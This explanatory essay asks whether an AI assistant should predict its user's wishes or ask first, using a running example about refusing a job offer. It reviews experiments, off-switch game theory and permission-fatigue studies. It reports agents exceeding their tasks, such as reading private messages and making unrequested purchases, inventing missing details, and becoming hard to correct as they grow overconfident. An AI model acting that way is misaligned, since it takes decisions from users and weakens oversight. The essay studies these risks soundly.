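More recent proposals would have agents use their predictions to bargain with other people's agents. They draw on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were easy and inexpensive. It usually isn't, because people have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) proposes giving everyone a personal advocate, an agent that would do most of this work. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

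The advocate would learn about its user from conversations, adjustable settings and continuous observation. It might know that the user tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, or would share a car to work if that added less than ten minutes to the journey. If the user's child had asthma, it could charge diesel lorries a high price to enter the street, and a lorry's agent would either pay the residents or take another route. Nobody could run such a market by asking residents about every offer, because a busy street might generate hundreds a day, most of them worth pennies, and the time a resident spent considering them would be worth more than the payments.

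Krier becomes more cautious as the stakes rise. When a developer wants to put up an ugly building among existing homes, the homeowners themselves privately enter the lowest payment each would accept, and software combines the figures into one offer. In another example, a health insurer offers a lower premium if the user authorizes the agent to discourage sugary purchases. Krier concedes that the agent's model of its user will never be perfect, and says the hardest part in practice will be designing an agent that is aligned to its user and showing that it is.

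He also leaves open whether an agent should correct its user's biases. People often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. An agent that predicted their choices would reproduce this bias, while one that corrected it would make deals they might have refused. The accuracy of the predictions can't determine which agent is better, because the second departs from them on purpose.

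Krier expects people to use agents first for the office thermostat, household chores and shared space in a block of flats, and to trust them with more as they prove useful. In time he would have them take part in political deliberation for citizens, though not in matters such as nuclear safety. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, describes a similarly broad role for agents, as faithful representatives that continuously align to people's preferences and negotiate for them. *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes more modest uses: changing phone companies, haggling over an internet bill and checking that someone has enough insurance.

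### Past choices against written instructions

Ellis and Huang tested whether an AI agent predicts people better from what they have chosen or from what they say they want. They ran the experiment online in early 2026 with adults in the United States, and kept 267 subjects after excluding others, mostly for pasting text into their instructions.

Each subject first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with varying prizes and probabilities. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They had to spend at least a minute on this and could look back at their choices. Subjects then chose from 13 new pairs themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with an agent's predictions. One decision, made by either the subject or an agent, determined a cash bonus, which gave subjects a reason to write useful instructions. They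 earned $12 on average, including $5 for finishing.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted the second set of choices, using different information about the subject each time.

| Information about the subject | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| The subject's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A description that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |
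| The 13 choices, in a standard economic model instead of Claude | 75% |

The three-point advantage of choices over instructions is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a question out of 13. On the easy pairs, where one lottery was clearly better, Claude was right 99% of the time with the subject's choices and 95% with the instructions. On the hard pairs, the figures were 69% and 66%. Claude could predict most answers without any information about the subject, because many people choose alike, and seeing all 13 of a subject's choices added only a little over one correct answer per person.

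The economic model assumed that people maximise expected utility with some random error, and estimated how much each subject disliked risk. It did about as well as Claude, and the small difference between them could easily be chance. This suggests that a more capable language model might not get much more out of the same 13 choices. The experiment also doesn't show how much better any method could have done. Some of the remaining errors may come from people who would have answered differently on another try, but no subject faced exactly the same pair twice, so we can't tell how many.

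Claude predicted as accurately from two earlier choices as from the written instructions when those choices came from the hard pairs or from pairs designed to reveal departures from expected utility. With two easy choices, its accuracy was only 68%, because almost everyone answers those the same way. An assistant might therefore learn more from a few decisions on which people differ than from hundreds of easy ones.

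Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to people's difficulty putting their preferences into words. Descriptions that Claude wrote from the same choices gave slightly better predictions than the subjects' instructions did, and nearly as good as those from the choices themselves, but they were more than six times as long as the instructions. The gap between the two methods tended to be smaller when subjects' instructions were more like Claude's descriptions, but this similarity accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the gap. In everyday use, an assistant could write such a description and let the user correct it, but the experiment did not test this.

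Choices helped most with people whose preferences were harder to describe. Many people would take a certain $30 over an 80% chance of $40, yet prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. This violates expected utility theory, because the second pair just divides both probabilities in the first pair by four. Among subjects who never violated the theory in this or related ways, choices had no clear advantage over instructions. Each violation lowered accuracy by 4.1 points with instructions and 2.6 points with choices.

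The averages also hide large differences between people. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects and instructions for 28%, while the two did equally well for the rest. Subjects had to pick which of the two agents should decide for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but they predicted this poorly. A setting that lets users choose whether an assistant follows their instructions or their habits may therefore do little to improve its accuracy.

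Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and got similar results, but the models differed when the two kinds of information pointed to different choices. Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of such cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Users who switch assistants could therefore find that the new one gives their instructions less weight, even if neither company mentions it.

These results support the claim that people describe their preferences badly, but they do not show that prediction can replace asking. The subjects wrote general instructions before they had seen the new lotteries. Nobody compared the agents with one that asked about each pair as it came up. Such an agent would have scored close to 100%, because accuracy was measured against the subject's own choices, while the best agent tested got about one choice in four wrong.

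The choices were also inconsequential. The bonuses were small, and every choice was of the same kind. The session took 27 minutes on average, so participants' circumstances were unlikely to change between the first set of lotteries and the second. Ellis and Huang want to see tests where what people say differs from what they do, for instance because they give in to temptation, and where the options differ in many more ways than lotteries do. Deciding on a job offer in another city can involve both.

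### Strong and weak forms of the view

The weak and more common form of the view is that a prediction may settle routine matters. Shahidi and colleagues and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy write mostly about shopping, bills and contracts. Krier starts with household matters, though he expects the range to grow. Prediction can work for such matters despite a fair number of mistakes, since most do little harm and the user can correct them.

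The strong form of the view is that a sufficiently accurate prediction may settle any matter, including a consequential one. Christiano's design comes closest, because an approval-directed agent chooses every action by predicted approval, however serious. But the agent may predict that the person wants to be asked, and Christiano had reservations about high-stakes cases. Gul and Pesendorfer provide a premise that a defender of the strong form could use, but they don't draw that conclusion themselves. Accepting Samuelson's theory doesn't commit anyone to either form, and Ellis and Huang compare sources of evidence without arguing that an agent may act on them in serious matters. None of these writers says that an assistant should turn down a job on its user's behalf without asking.

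Anyone defending this view would have to show that the assistant is accurate enough to skip the question. On the figures above, it would have to be wrong less than about 0.7% of the time. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 450 correct predictions in a row, and no one makes that many decisions about job offers. The evidence would therefore have to come from other people's decisions, and would show only that the assistant is usually right about people whose records resemble Lena's. Her records would also resemble those of someone who refused two jobs because she loved her city.

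The weak form avoids this problem but needs a way to tell which matters are routine. The MIT list of chores that agents could take over includes insurance, where checking someone's cover is harmless but switching them to a cheaper plan may be consequential. If the assistant decides for itself that a matter is routine, that judgement is also a prediction about the user. If it is wrong, the assistant won't ask the question that could have caught its other mistakes.

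## The view that the assistant should stay uncertain and ask

On the second view, Lena's records are evidence about what she wants, but the assistant should never treat its conclusions as final while she can still correct them. Much of the theory comes from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied how a machine could help a person who has not spelled out their goals.

### The assistance game

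*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. The human knows what she values, while the robot has only a probability for each possibility. At every step, both see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did. Both then receive the same score, which depends only on the human's values, so the robot can do well only by learning what she values and acting on it.

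Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, infers a person's goal from their behaviour, assuming they pursue it efficiently. A robot that watched a person each morning could infer that she wants coffee, but it should not adopt getting coffee for itself as a goal. In an assistance game, the robot's goal is always to benefit the human, and its belief that she wants coffee helps it do so. If she leaves the cup untouched, the robot should reconsider that belief. Similarly, Lena's two refusals are evidence about what she values, not instructions to refuse again.

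The shared score also gives the human a reason to teach the robot what she values. In one example, she makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples. The robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

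Lena's records resemble the two staples. She wrote her emails to employers and friends, not to teach an assistant, so they show that she refused but not how close she came to accepting. The assistant could learn more from one sentence addressed to it than from both refusals.

Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, stated the idea as three principles in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and restates them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Answering a question is also behaviour, so under the third principle the assistant can learn by asking as well as by watching.

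Russell adds that uncertainty about the goal changes what a machine should do only if more evidence can arrive. If none can, the machine may as well average over the possible goals and pursue the average. Under the threshold rule described earlier, the assistant does this when it weighs a correct refusal against a mistaken one and concludes that it should send the email. That would be easier to defend if nobody could reach Lena, but she can be reached by phone.

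### What a question is worth

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to a single decision. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, it does not know. It can act at once, do nothing (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. A human who knows U and chooses sensibly will allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative. This gives the inequality

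E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E is an average weighted by probability. The left side is the value of waiting: the human picks the better option in each case, and the average comes afterwards. On the right, the robot averages first and must then pick one option for every case. Choosing case by case can't do worse than choosing once, and it does better whenever the action might help and might also do harm. The difference between the two sides is the value of asking, before subtracting what the question costs.

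With the earlier figures for Lena (100 for a correct refusal and −300 for a mistaken one), sending the refusal without asking her has an expected value of 20. Asking first has an expected value of 79, if we subtract 1 for her having to answer a question.

Suppose the assistant is also 80% sure she would like a table at her usual restaurant on Friday. A booking is worth 5 if she wants it and −2 if she has to cancel it.

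Acting: 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.6

Asking: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 3.0

The assistant should ask about the job but book the table without asking, even though it is equally sure of both. Asking about the job prevents an expected loss of 60, while asking about the table prevents an expected loss of 0.4, which is less than the burden of asking. The case for asking is therefore stronger when a mistake would cause a greater loss.

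The value of asking stops growing once a mistaken refusal is worth −400. At that point, sending a refusal without asking would be worth nothing on average, and if a mistake were any worse, an assistant that could not ask would do nothing. From there on, asking is worth 80 however bad the mistake, because it lets the assistant send the refusals Lena does want.

All this assumes that the human answers correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the counterexample of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. When people make mistakes, deferring to them helps only if the robot's uncertainty is large enough to outweigh their errors. Lena would not have to be very reliable. If she answered wrongly with probability ε, asking would be worth 79 − 140ε, which is more than 20 as long as she is wrong less than 42% of the time.

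*CAPTURE* (2026) proves that, in the simpler case where all mistakes are equally bad, asking is worthwhile when the agent's chance of error exceeds the penalty for asking plus the error rate of the answers. By that rule, asking Lena is worthwhile only if her answers are wrong less than 20% of the time. The limit is higher with the earlier figures because most of her wrong answers would only stop a refusal she wanted, which is a third as bad as losing a job she wanted.

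### Choosing what to ask

An assistant's user model may have hundreds of gaps, and asking about all of them would be intolerable. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, describe a way to choose which questions to ask. For each possible question, a language model estimates how likely each answer is and how it would change the agent's beliefs. The question's value is how much the answer would improve the agent's decision on average, minus the burden on the user. A question isn't worth asking if every answer would lead to the same action. The agent asks the most valuable question, updates its beliefs and repeats this until no remaining question would help enough to justify the burden.

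Lena's assistant could ask whether she wants to refuse, or it could ask why she refused before. Suppose there is a one in four chance that she stayed because of her father, in which case she would refuse the new offer only 20% of the time. If she stayed for any other reason, she is certain to refuse, which makes the overall probability of refusal the assistant's 0.8. The assistant should send the refusal only if she gives a reason other than her father. On these invented figures, asking for the reason is worth 0.75 × 100 − 1 = 74, slightly less than the 79 from asking directly whether she wants to refuse.

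*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. The two methods can give different results. Learning which district Lena would live in might greatly reduce uncertainty about the move without affecting whether she wants to make it.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, recommending flights and shopping online. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. When an agent had to ask a fixed number of questions, its score rose at first and then fell as the penalties for asking outweighed the benefit. The new method also asked too much when the penalty per question was very high. In one such test it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. The method applies the same penalty to every question, but a person's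 tenth interruption of the day is probably more annoying than the first.

It also values an answer only for the task in hand, although a person may use the same assistant for years. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, propose counting later uses as well, which they call active preference acquisition. Suppose it costs 0.15 to ask which seat someone prefers, and knowing the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05. No single booking justifies the question, so an agent that considers one task at a time will never ask. Over four bookings the answer is worth 0.20, more than it cost. In general, the question pays if

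expected gain over all future tasks > effort of answering + risk of disclosing the answer

Their agent first lists preferences missing from its user model and estimates how often each kind of task will come up. It then runs sample tasks with and without each missing preference to see how much each one would improve its choices. Finally, it asks the questions whose benefit most outweighs the burden of asking, within a limit for each interaction.

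Wang and colleagues tested this on 180 simulated users, each with 27 attributes, about half of them hidden from the agent. The table shows average results over ten tasks such as booking travel, choosing restaurants and scheduling meetings. Net utility is the quality of the agent's choices minus a penalty for asking.

| How the agent chose its questions | Questions asked | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
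| Asked nothing | 0 | 6.29 |
| Asked everything it was allowed to | 13.5 | 4.92 |
| Asked what a language model thought most important | 11.3 | 5.63 |
| Asked when the current task justified it | 2.0 | 6.66 |
| Asked when future tasks justified it | 3.7 | 6.76 |
| Knew the hidden answers and the future | 2.1 | 7.06 |

Asking everything produced the best choices of any realistic method, but the improvement was too small to justify the questions, and the agent would have done better overall by asking nothing. Relying on the language model to judge which details mattered also worked poorly, because the agent then asked for every hidden detail that looked personal but never affected any task, such as a favourite colour.

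Counting future tasks gave only a small advantage over considering the current task alone, and over ten tasks the difference could be due to chance. Over 20 tasks, about a third of the missing preferences worth asking about were worth it only because the answers could be reused. The new method, which counts future tasks, acquired 80% of these preferences, while the current-task method acquired 5%. Among the users who had such preferences, the advantage in net utility was larger and unlikely to be due to chance. The agent with perfect foresight acquired only 45% of them, which suggests that the new method still asks too much.

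The simulated users always knew the answer and gave it accurately, except that they refused to discuss highly sensitive matters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real people may answer vaguely, change their minds or find the questions annoying, and the test included none of this.

Reusing an answer matters most for small preferences that come up often. A job offer in another city may come up only once in several years, but asking about it is worthwhile even if the answer is used only once. An answer stored in advance could also mislead. If the assistant had asked Lena two years ago whether she would move for work, she might have said no because of her father, and that answer would now be as out of date as the refusals.

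### Tired users and automatic approval

Asking too many questions can defeat the purpose, because people stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that work with users' files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users turn on a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative to constant prompts in commercial agents is often to let another language model review the actions, which leaves the user little or no control.

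People who do answer may approve out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. According to the developer Simon Willison, one prompt in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it, according to the software site Hyrax. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automated review the default, and paid testers may be less careful than people working on their own files. Still, a rate this low is hard to explain by the testers' lack of motivation alone.

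Asking Lena would lose most of its value if she approved out of habit. Suppose she always approves a refusal she wants, but catches one she doesn't want only 13.6% of the time. Asking would then be worth about 27 instead of 79. If she caught only 5% of unwanted refusals, it would be worth 22. If she approved everything, it would be worth 19, one less than sending the refusal without asking, because she would have spent some effort on a question that changed nothing.

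Lena would probably consider a question about her career more carefully than a programmer considers the fiftieth command of the afternoon. Anthropic's data offers some support for this, since Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. They may read plans more carefully than individual commands, though plans may also be wrong more often. Either way, an assistant has reason to save its questions for matters its user would want to think about.

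An assistant that asks its user less often will not necessarily get more careful answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the participants had asked for, such as reading their private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

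The second group saw about 11 prompts instead of the first group's 18, but blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60%. The second group had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which left most decisions for later, and when prompted they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but the study wasn't designed to find out why they approved more.

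People sometimes want an action they did not request. Most people in both groups let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have been glad it did. The participants also had no real money or messages at risk. The experiment therefore shows how readily people let an agent exceed its task, but not how often they regret it.

The wording of a question may matter as much as the number of questions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate, and that the effect of a warning depended strongly on its design. With agents, the action a person is approving may also not contain the information they need. "Send this email?" would tell Lena very little. A better question would mention that she turned down two similar offers while her father was ill, that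 he has since recovered, and that the employer may not keep the job open after a refusal.

An assistant could also predict which permissions a user would grant and ask only about the rest. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports 94.4% accuracy for the predictions its model was most confident about. That would be accurate enough for the restaurant, where a 5.6% chance of error means an expected loss of about 0.1. For the job, the expected loss would be about 17, so the assistant should still ask.

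Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*, suggest interruption budgets, which would limit how often an agent may interrupt, and permission ladders, which could give it more freedom one step at a time. Both are research proposals that the workshop did not test. A budget would force an assistant to decide which questions matter most, but the assistant should still be able to ask about a job offer if the budget has run out.

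Automatic approval also makes behaviour harder to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. An assistant that treated each approval as evidence of what its user wants would become more confident as the user's attention declined.

### Confidence in a wrong model

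The value of asking depends on the assistant's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose it concludes from the two refusals that Lena loves her city, and raises its probability that she will refuse from 0.8 to 0.998. It now calculates that a question would prevent an expected loss of only 0.6, which is less than the burden of asking, so it sends the refusal. It expects this to be worth about 99, while the true average is still 20. The records will then contain three refusals, and the assistant will have even less reason to ask when the next offer arrives.

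In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, the robot's incentive to defer shrinks to nothing as it becomes certain, whether or not it is right. They warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, but an underconfident one will be ineffective. Programming an assistant to doubt everything would therefore not solve the problem, because it would also ask about minor choices such as restaurant bookings.

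Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a related result for people whose reasoning is limited. A robot that helps such a person will remain under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what they value, instead of relying on a single best guess. This condition is not sufficient, because an assistant that puts the probability at 0.998 meets it even though it represents its uncertainty badly.

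Dong and colleagues found that language models gave reasonably calibrated probabilities when guessing animals but less calibrated ones when diagnosing diseases, where the test set the stakes ten times higher. Models also tend to ask too few questions, and *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites tests in which agents invented missing details instead of requesting them.

A safer approach is to require the assistant to ask before any consequential decision, however confident it is. Kaur and colleagues suggest something similar when they call for systems that treat low-risk suggestions differently from actions involving more commitment. Lena would occasionally have to answer a question whose answer the assistant already knew. Each unnecessary question counts as a loss of 1, so 300 of them would equal one mistaken refusal. The assistant would still have to recognise which decisions are consequential, but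 it could do that from the kind of decision and its possible outcomes, without working out what she wants.

### When the person does not know

The basic assistance game assumes that the human knows what she values and that her values don't change. But Lena may read a clear question and not know the answer. Russell notes that researchers have extended the model to people who are still learning their own preferences. If Lena is one of them, the assistant can't treat her first answer as final, and may do better to help her work out what she prefers.

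De Peuter and Kaski, in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, describe an assistant for people who cannot state their goal precisely, such as an architect who will recognise a good design but can't define one. It makes "have you considered" suggestions and learns from what the person does next. A rejection may reflect a preference, or it may reflect a misunderstanding or bias, so the assistant estimates both. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing stock, this worked better than first learning the person's goal and then taking over. A version that could also act by itself did better still, but lost some of the safety that comes from leaving every action to the person.

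Lena's assistant could show her some flats, work out what the move would do to her finances, or suggest a weekend in the new city. Her reactions would help the assistant, and would probably help Lena even more. But Lena might not have a fixed goal, whereas the simulated users had one from the start, even though they could not describe it.

She may also understand both options well but be unable to rank them, because a better career and a life near her father are too different to compare. Benavoli and colleagues show that when someone has to choose between such options repeatedly, their choices may vary at random, which an assistant will mistake for irrationality. In the off-switch game, the less rational a person appears, the weaker the robot's reason to defer to them. A person could therefore lose influence over a choice because it is hard. Benavoli and colleagues propose allowing people's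 preferences to be incomplete, so that "I can't compare these" counts as an answer.

An assistant that accepted this answer could, if Lena agreed, ask the employer for more time so that she could think. More time will help if she has a preference she has not yet worked out, but not if her preference would form only after she moved.

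## The view that major decisions form preferences

On the third view, Lena may be unable to say whether she wants the job because she has no preference about it yet. In that case, more records would not help her assistant, and if it asked her, she might make up an answer on the spot. Psychologists reached a modest version of this idea by asking people about bets, and philosophers reached a stronger one by thinking about decisions such as having a child, emigrating or taking up a religion.

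### Two rankings of the same bets

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked students about pairs of bets like this one:

| | If it wins | If it loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

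The students picked whether they would rather play the safe bet or the long shot in each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the 173 students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Students rated their preferences just as strong in the pairs they later reversed as in the others, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals.

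Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, so the $16 prize raises the price they set. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, and the size of the prize matters less.

That experiment involved no money, but in another, 14 students played the bets for cash on a roulette wheel. They gave each answer three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last. They still chose the safe bet while pricing the long shot higher in 32% of cases, and did the opposite in only 5%. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with one student who had chosen the safe bet three times and asked more for the long shot each time. When the experimenter asked if he was satisfied with his answers, he said "Yeah". Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) later found the same reversals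 among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

People are more consistent when they only have to choose. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, offered 184 people an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50. Each person chose between the two bets eight times and also valued them in two ways. They named the sum each bet was worth to them, and they chose repeatedly between each bet and various guaranteed amounts, from which the researchers worked out the bet's value.

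When people named a sum, 117 of them showed the usual reversal and one showed the opposite. When the researchers inferred the values from choices, only 13 people showed a reversal in either direction. The long shot's average value was £18.32 when people named it and £6.55 when it was inferred from their choices. Eighty-five people valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, but chose the safe bet all eight times.

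An assistant that learned only from choices might therefore infer fairly orderly preferences. But the sums people named were orderly too, since those who put a high value on one long shot usually did the same with another. Each method gives a stable ranking, but the rankings differ, and Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which one reflects people's true preferences.

Lena's assistant could ask whether she would take the job or what salary would persuade her to move. If she is like the people in these experiments, the second question may make her think more about money, and her answers to the two questions may not agree.

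The assistant's own estimates may have the same fault. A 2026 forum post, *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, reports 25,920 tests on four language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, even on their highest reasoning settings. Gumbo has a language model score benefits and costs separately, so it might favour a different action if the model compared the actions directly.

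People do have some preferences before anyone asks. Almost everyone would rather win $16 than $4, but people seem to work out the rest when asked. The people offered the bets also knew everything relevant about them, whereas Lena knows little about her life in the new city. In *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, McCoy and Ullman (2019) connect this research to life-changing choices and ask whether people facing them have any preferences to base a decision on.

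### Opting, converting and drifting

In *Big Decisions* (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit argues that decision theory works only for middle-sized decisions, just as Newton's physics works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies. At one extreme, someone offered a bowl of identical sweets has no reason to choose one over another, and simply picks. At the other extreme are big decisions, such as Edward VIII's decision to give up the throne for the woman he loved.

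Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, an earlier version of the essay, uses "opting" for a decision with four features. It is likely to transform what the person believes and values. She cannot reverse it, or only at a prohibitive cost. She knows both of these things when she decides. And the option she rejects stays with her afterwards, perhaps as a yardstick for judging the life she chose. The argument then runs:

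1. A choice is rational if it best satisfies the person's desires, given her beliefs.
2. Opting changes how she forms her beliefs and desires, and she cannot know in advance what the change will be.
3. She can assess the options only with the beliefs and desires she has now.
4. So the usual idea of a rational choice does not fit opting.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Decision theory provides ways to calculate how learning a new fact should alter a person's other beliefs, but Ullmann-Margalit means a deeper change, in what a person notices and how she comes to value things. A user model that includes Lena's liking for quiet evenings could account for the noise of the new city, but could not easily account for her coming to find quiet evenings dull.

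Ullmann-Margalit does not conclude that people who opt are irrational, since a choice can be sensible without being the best one by some fixed standard. Lena also may not be opting. If she could return to a similar job after a year, her decision would be middle-sized and the argument would not apply. But if her father died while she was away, she could not make up the year she had missed with him.

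Some people change their lives without opting. A person who converts knows that her life is about to change but feels she has no alternative, and she usually comes to condemn her old life. A person who drifts makes a series of small decisions and sees only later that together they settled a large one. Ullmann-Margalit quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that people can end up locked into a career or marriage without ever definitely deciding on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes love in similar terms. Smiling at someone, or having coffee or dinner with them, does not transform a person's life, but decades later the relationship has transformed it.

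An assistant can make drifting easier. Suppose Lena's assistant renews her lease, declines a recruiter's call and fills her weekends with visits to her father. Each action fits her past behaviour and none seems consequential, so a rule that requires the assistant to ask only about major decisions would allow them all. After two years she would find it much harder to leave, although nobody had decided that she should stay.

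### What Lena cannot know before she moves

The philosopher L. A. Paul made a related argument in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers you a single chance to become a vampire. You have toured castles in Romania and talked to vampires, who all recommend it, as does a friend who has become one. But your friend now judges the life by a vampire's tastes, which you do not share.

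The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises Paul's reasoning, which comes to this:

1. Before a transformative experience, a person does not know what it will be like.
2. The experience will change how she values things.
3. To choose rationally, she would have to compare the value to her of having the experience with the value of avoiding it.
4. She cannot straightforwardly do this, so she cannot make the choice rationally.

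One of Paul's main examples is becoming a parent (Oxford University Press, 2021). Lena's move fits the first premise less well, because she has lived in a city and held jobs before, and she can visit the new place for a week. The second premise is more plausible, at least over several years. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions*, Shahar Hechtlinger counts big career changes and moves to another country among the decisions that can change what it is like to be you.

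Paul's argument and Ullmann-Margalit's are both compatible with Lena's choice being predictable. Many people may refuse such offers because staying is familiar, and an assistant could learn to predict this very accurately. That accuracy would not show that it had learned how they rank the two lives, because they might have no such ranking. Evidence that assistants predict choices well therefore doesn't refute this view.

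Agnes Callard, in her 2018 account of aspiration, is more hopeful about what a person can do before deciding. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes aspiration as the activity through which someone comes to value a thing she at first only partly understands. The argument is that people can work towards a value they do not yet fully hold, and that their preferences while doing so give an incomplete picture of it. Those preferences are therefore a poor guide to whether the effort is worthwhile, and a person can reasonably continue without a settled ranking.

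Suppose Lena has begun to want more demanding work but can't say exactly what appeals to her about it. She has read a few articles and had lunch with someone who does such work. A system like PASK might discard the articles and the lunch as anomalies, because her records also show three years of apparent contentment with easier work. An assistant that took aspiration seriously would help her try more of the demanding work before she had to decide.

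### Can other people's experience settle it?

In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa reply to Paul that a person can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. The Open Encyclopedia lists them among those who think other people's reports can be enough. Lena could talk to colleagues who took jobs elsewhere, and her assistant could look for surveys of people in her position. Ullmann-Margalit points out in a note to *Big Decisions* that marrying is rare in any one life but common across a population. The same is true of moving for work.

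This is a good answer to Paul's first premise. Whether it answers the second depends on what the reports contain. Suppose a survey found that 85% of people who moved were glad they had, and 85% of people who turned down such jobs were glad they had stayed. Both groups might be right about their own lives. If people tend to grow into whichever life they choose, the survey would give Lena no reason to prefer either.

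If the figures were 85% and 40%, she could learn much more from them, although the people who moved may have been keener to go than she is. Reports are most useful when they show that people regret choosing an option even after it has had time to change them.

Predicting the change correctly does not always solve the problem. *Big Decisions* describes a man who hesitated to have a child because his friends had all become boring after having children. He eventually had one, became boring as he had expected, and was happy. More information would not have helped him decide whether to trust his earlier contempt for that life or his later enjoyment of it.

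A post on the Oxford University Press blog raises the question of whose values should count in such cases: those of the person deciding, those of the people she might become, or some compromise. According to the Open Encyclopedia, Richard Pettigrew's 2019 answer is to treat the decision as a social dilemma and seek the most value for present and future selves together. A simple way to do this is to average their scores. The scores below are invented.

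| | Moving | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Lena's score now | 40 | 60 |
| Her score after five years of that life | 80 | 70 |

Let w be the weight on her present score and 1 − w the weight on her later one. Moving is worth 40w + 80(1 − w), and staying is worth 60w + 70(1 − w). Moving is worth more when w is less than one third. If both scores count equally, staying is worth 65 and moving 60. If her present score counts for a quarter, moving is worth 70 and staying 67.5.

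Weighting the selves makes a calculation possible again, but the result depends on w, which Lena's records don't determine. The calculation also assumes that a score of 80 means the same to a later Lena as it does to her now, although a more contented person might score everything higher. If her assistant chose w, it would be making the major decision for her while appearing only to calculate.

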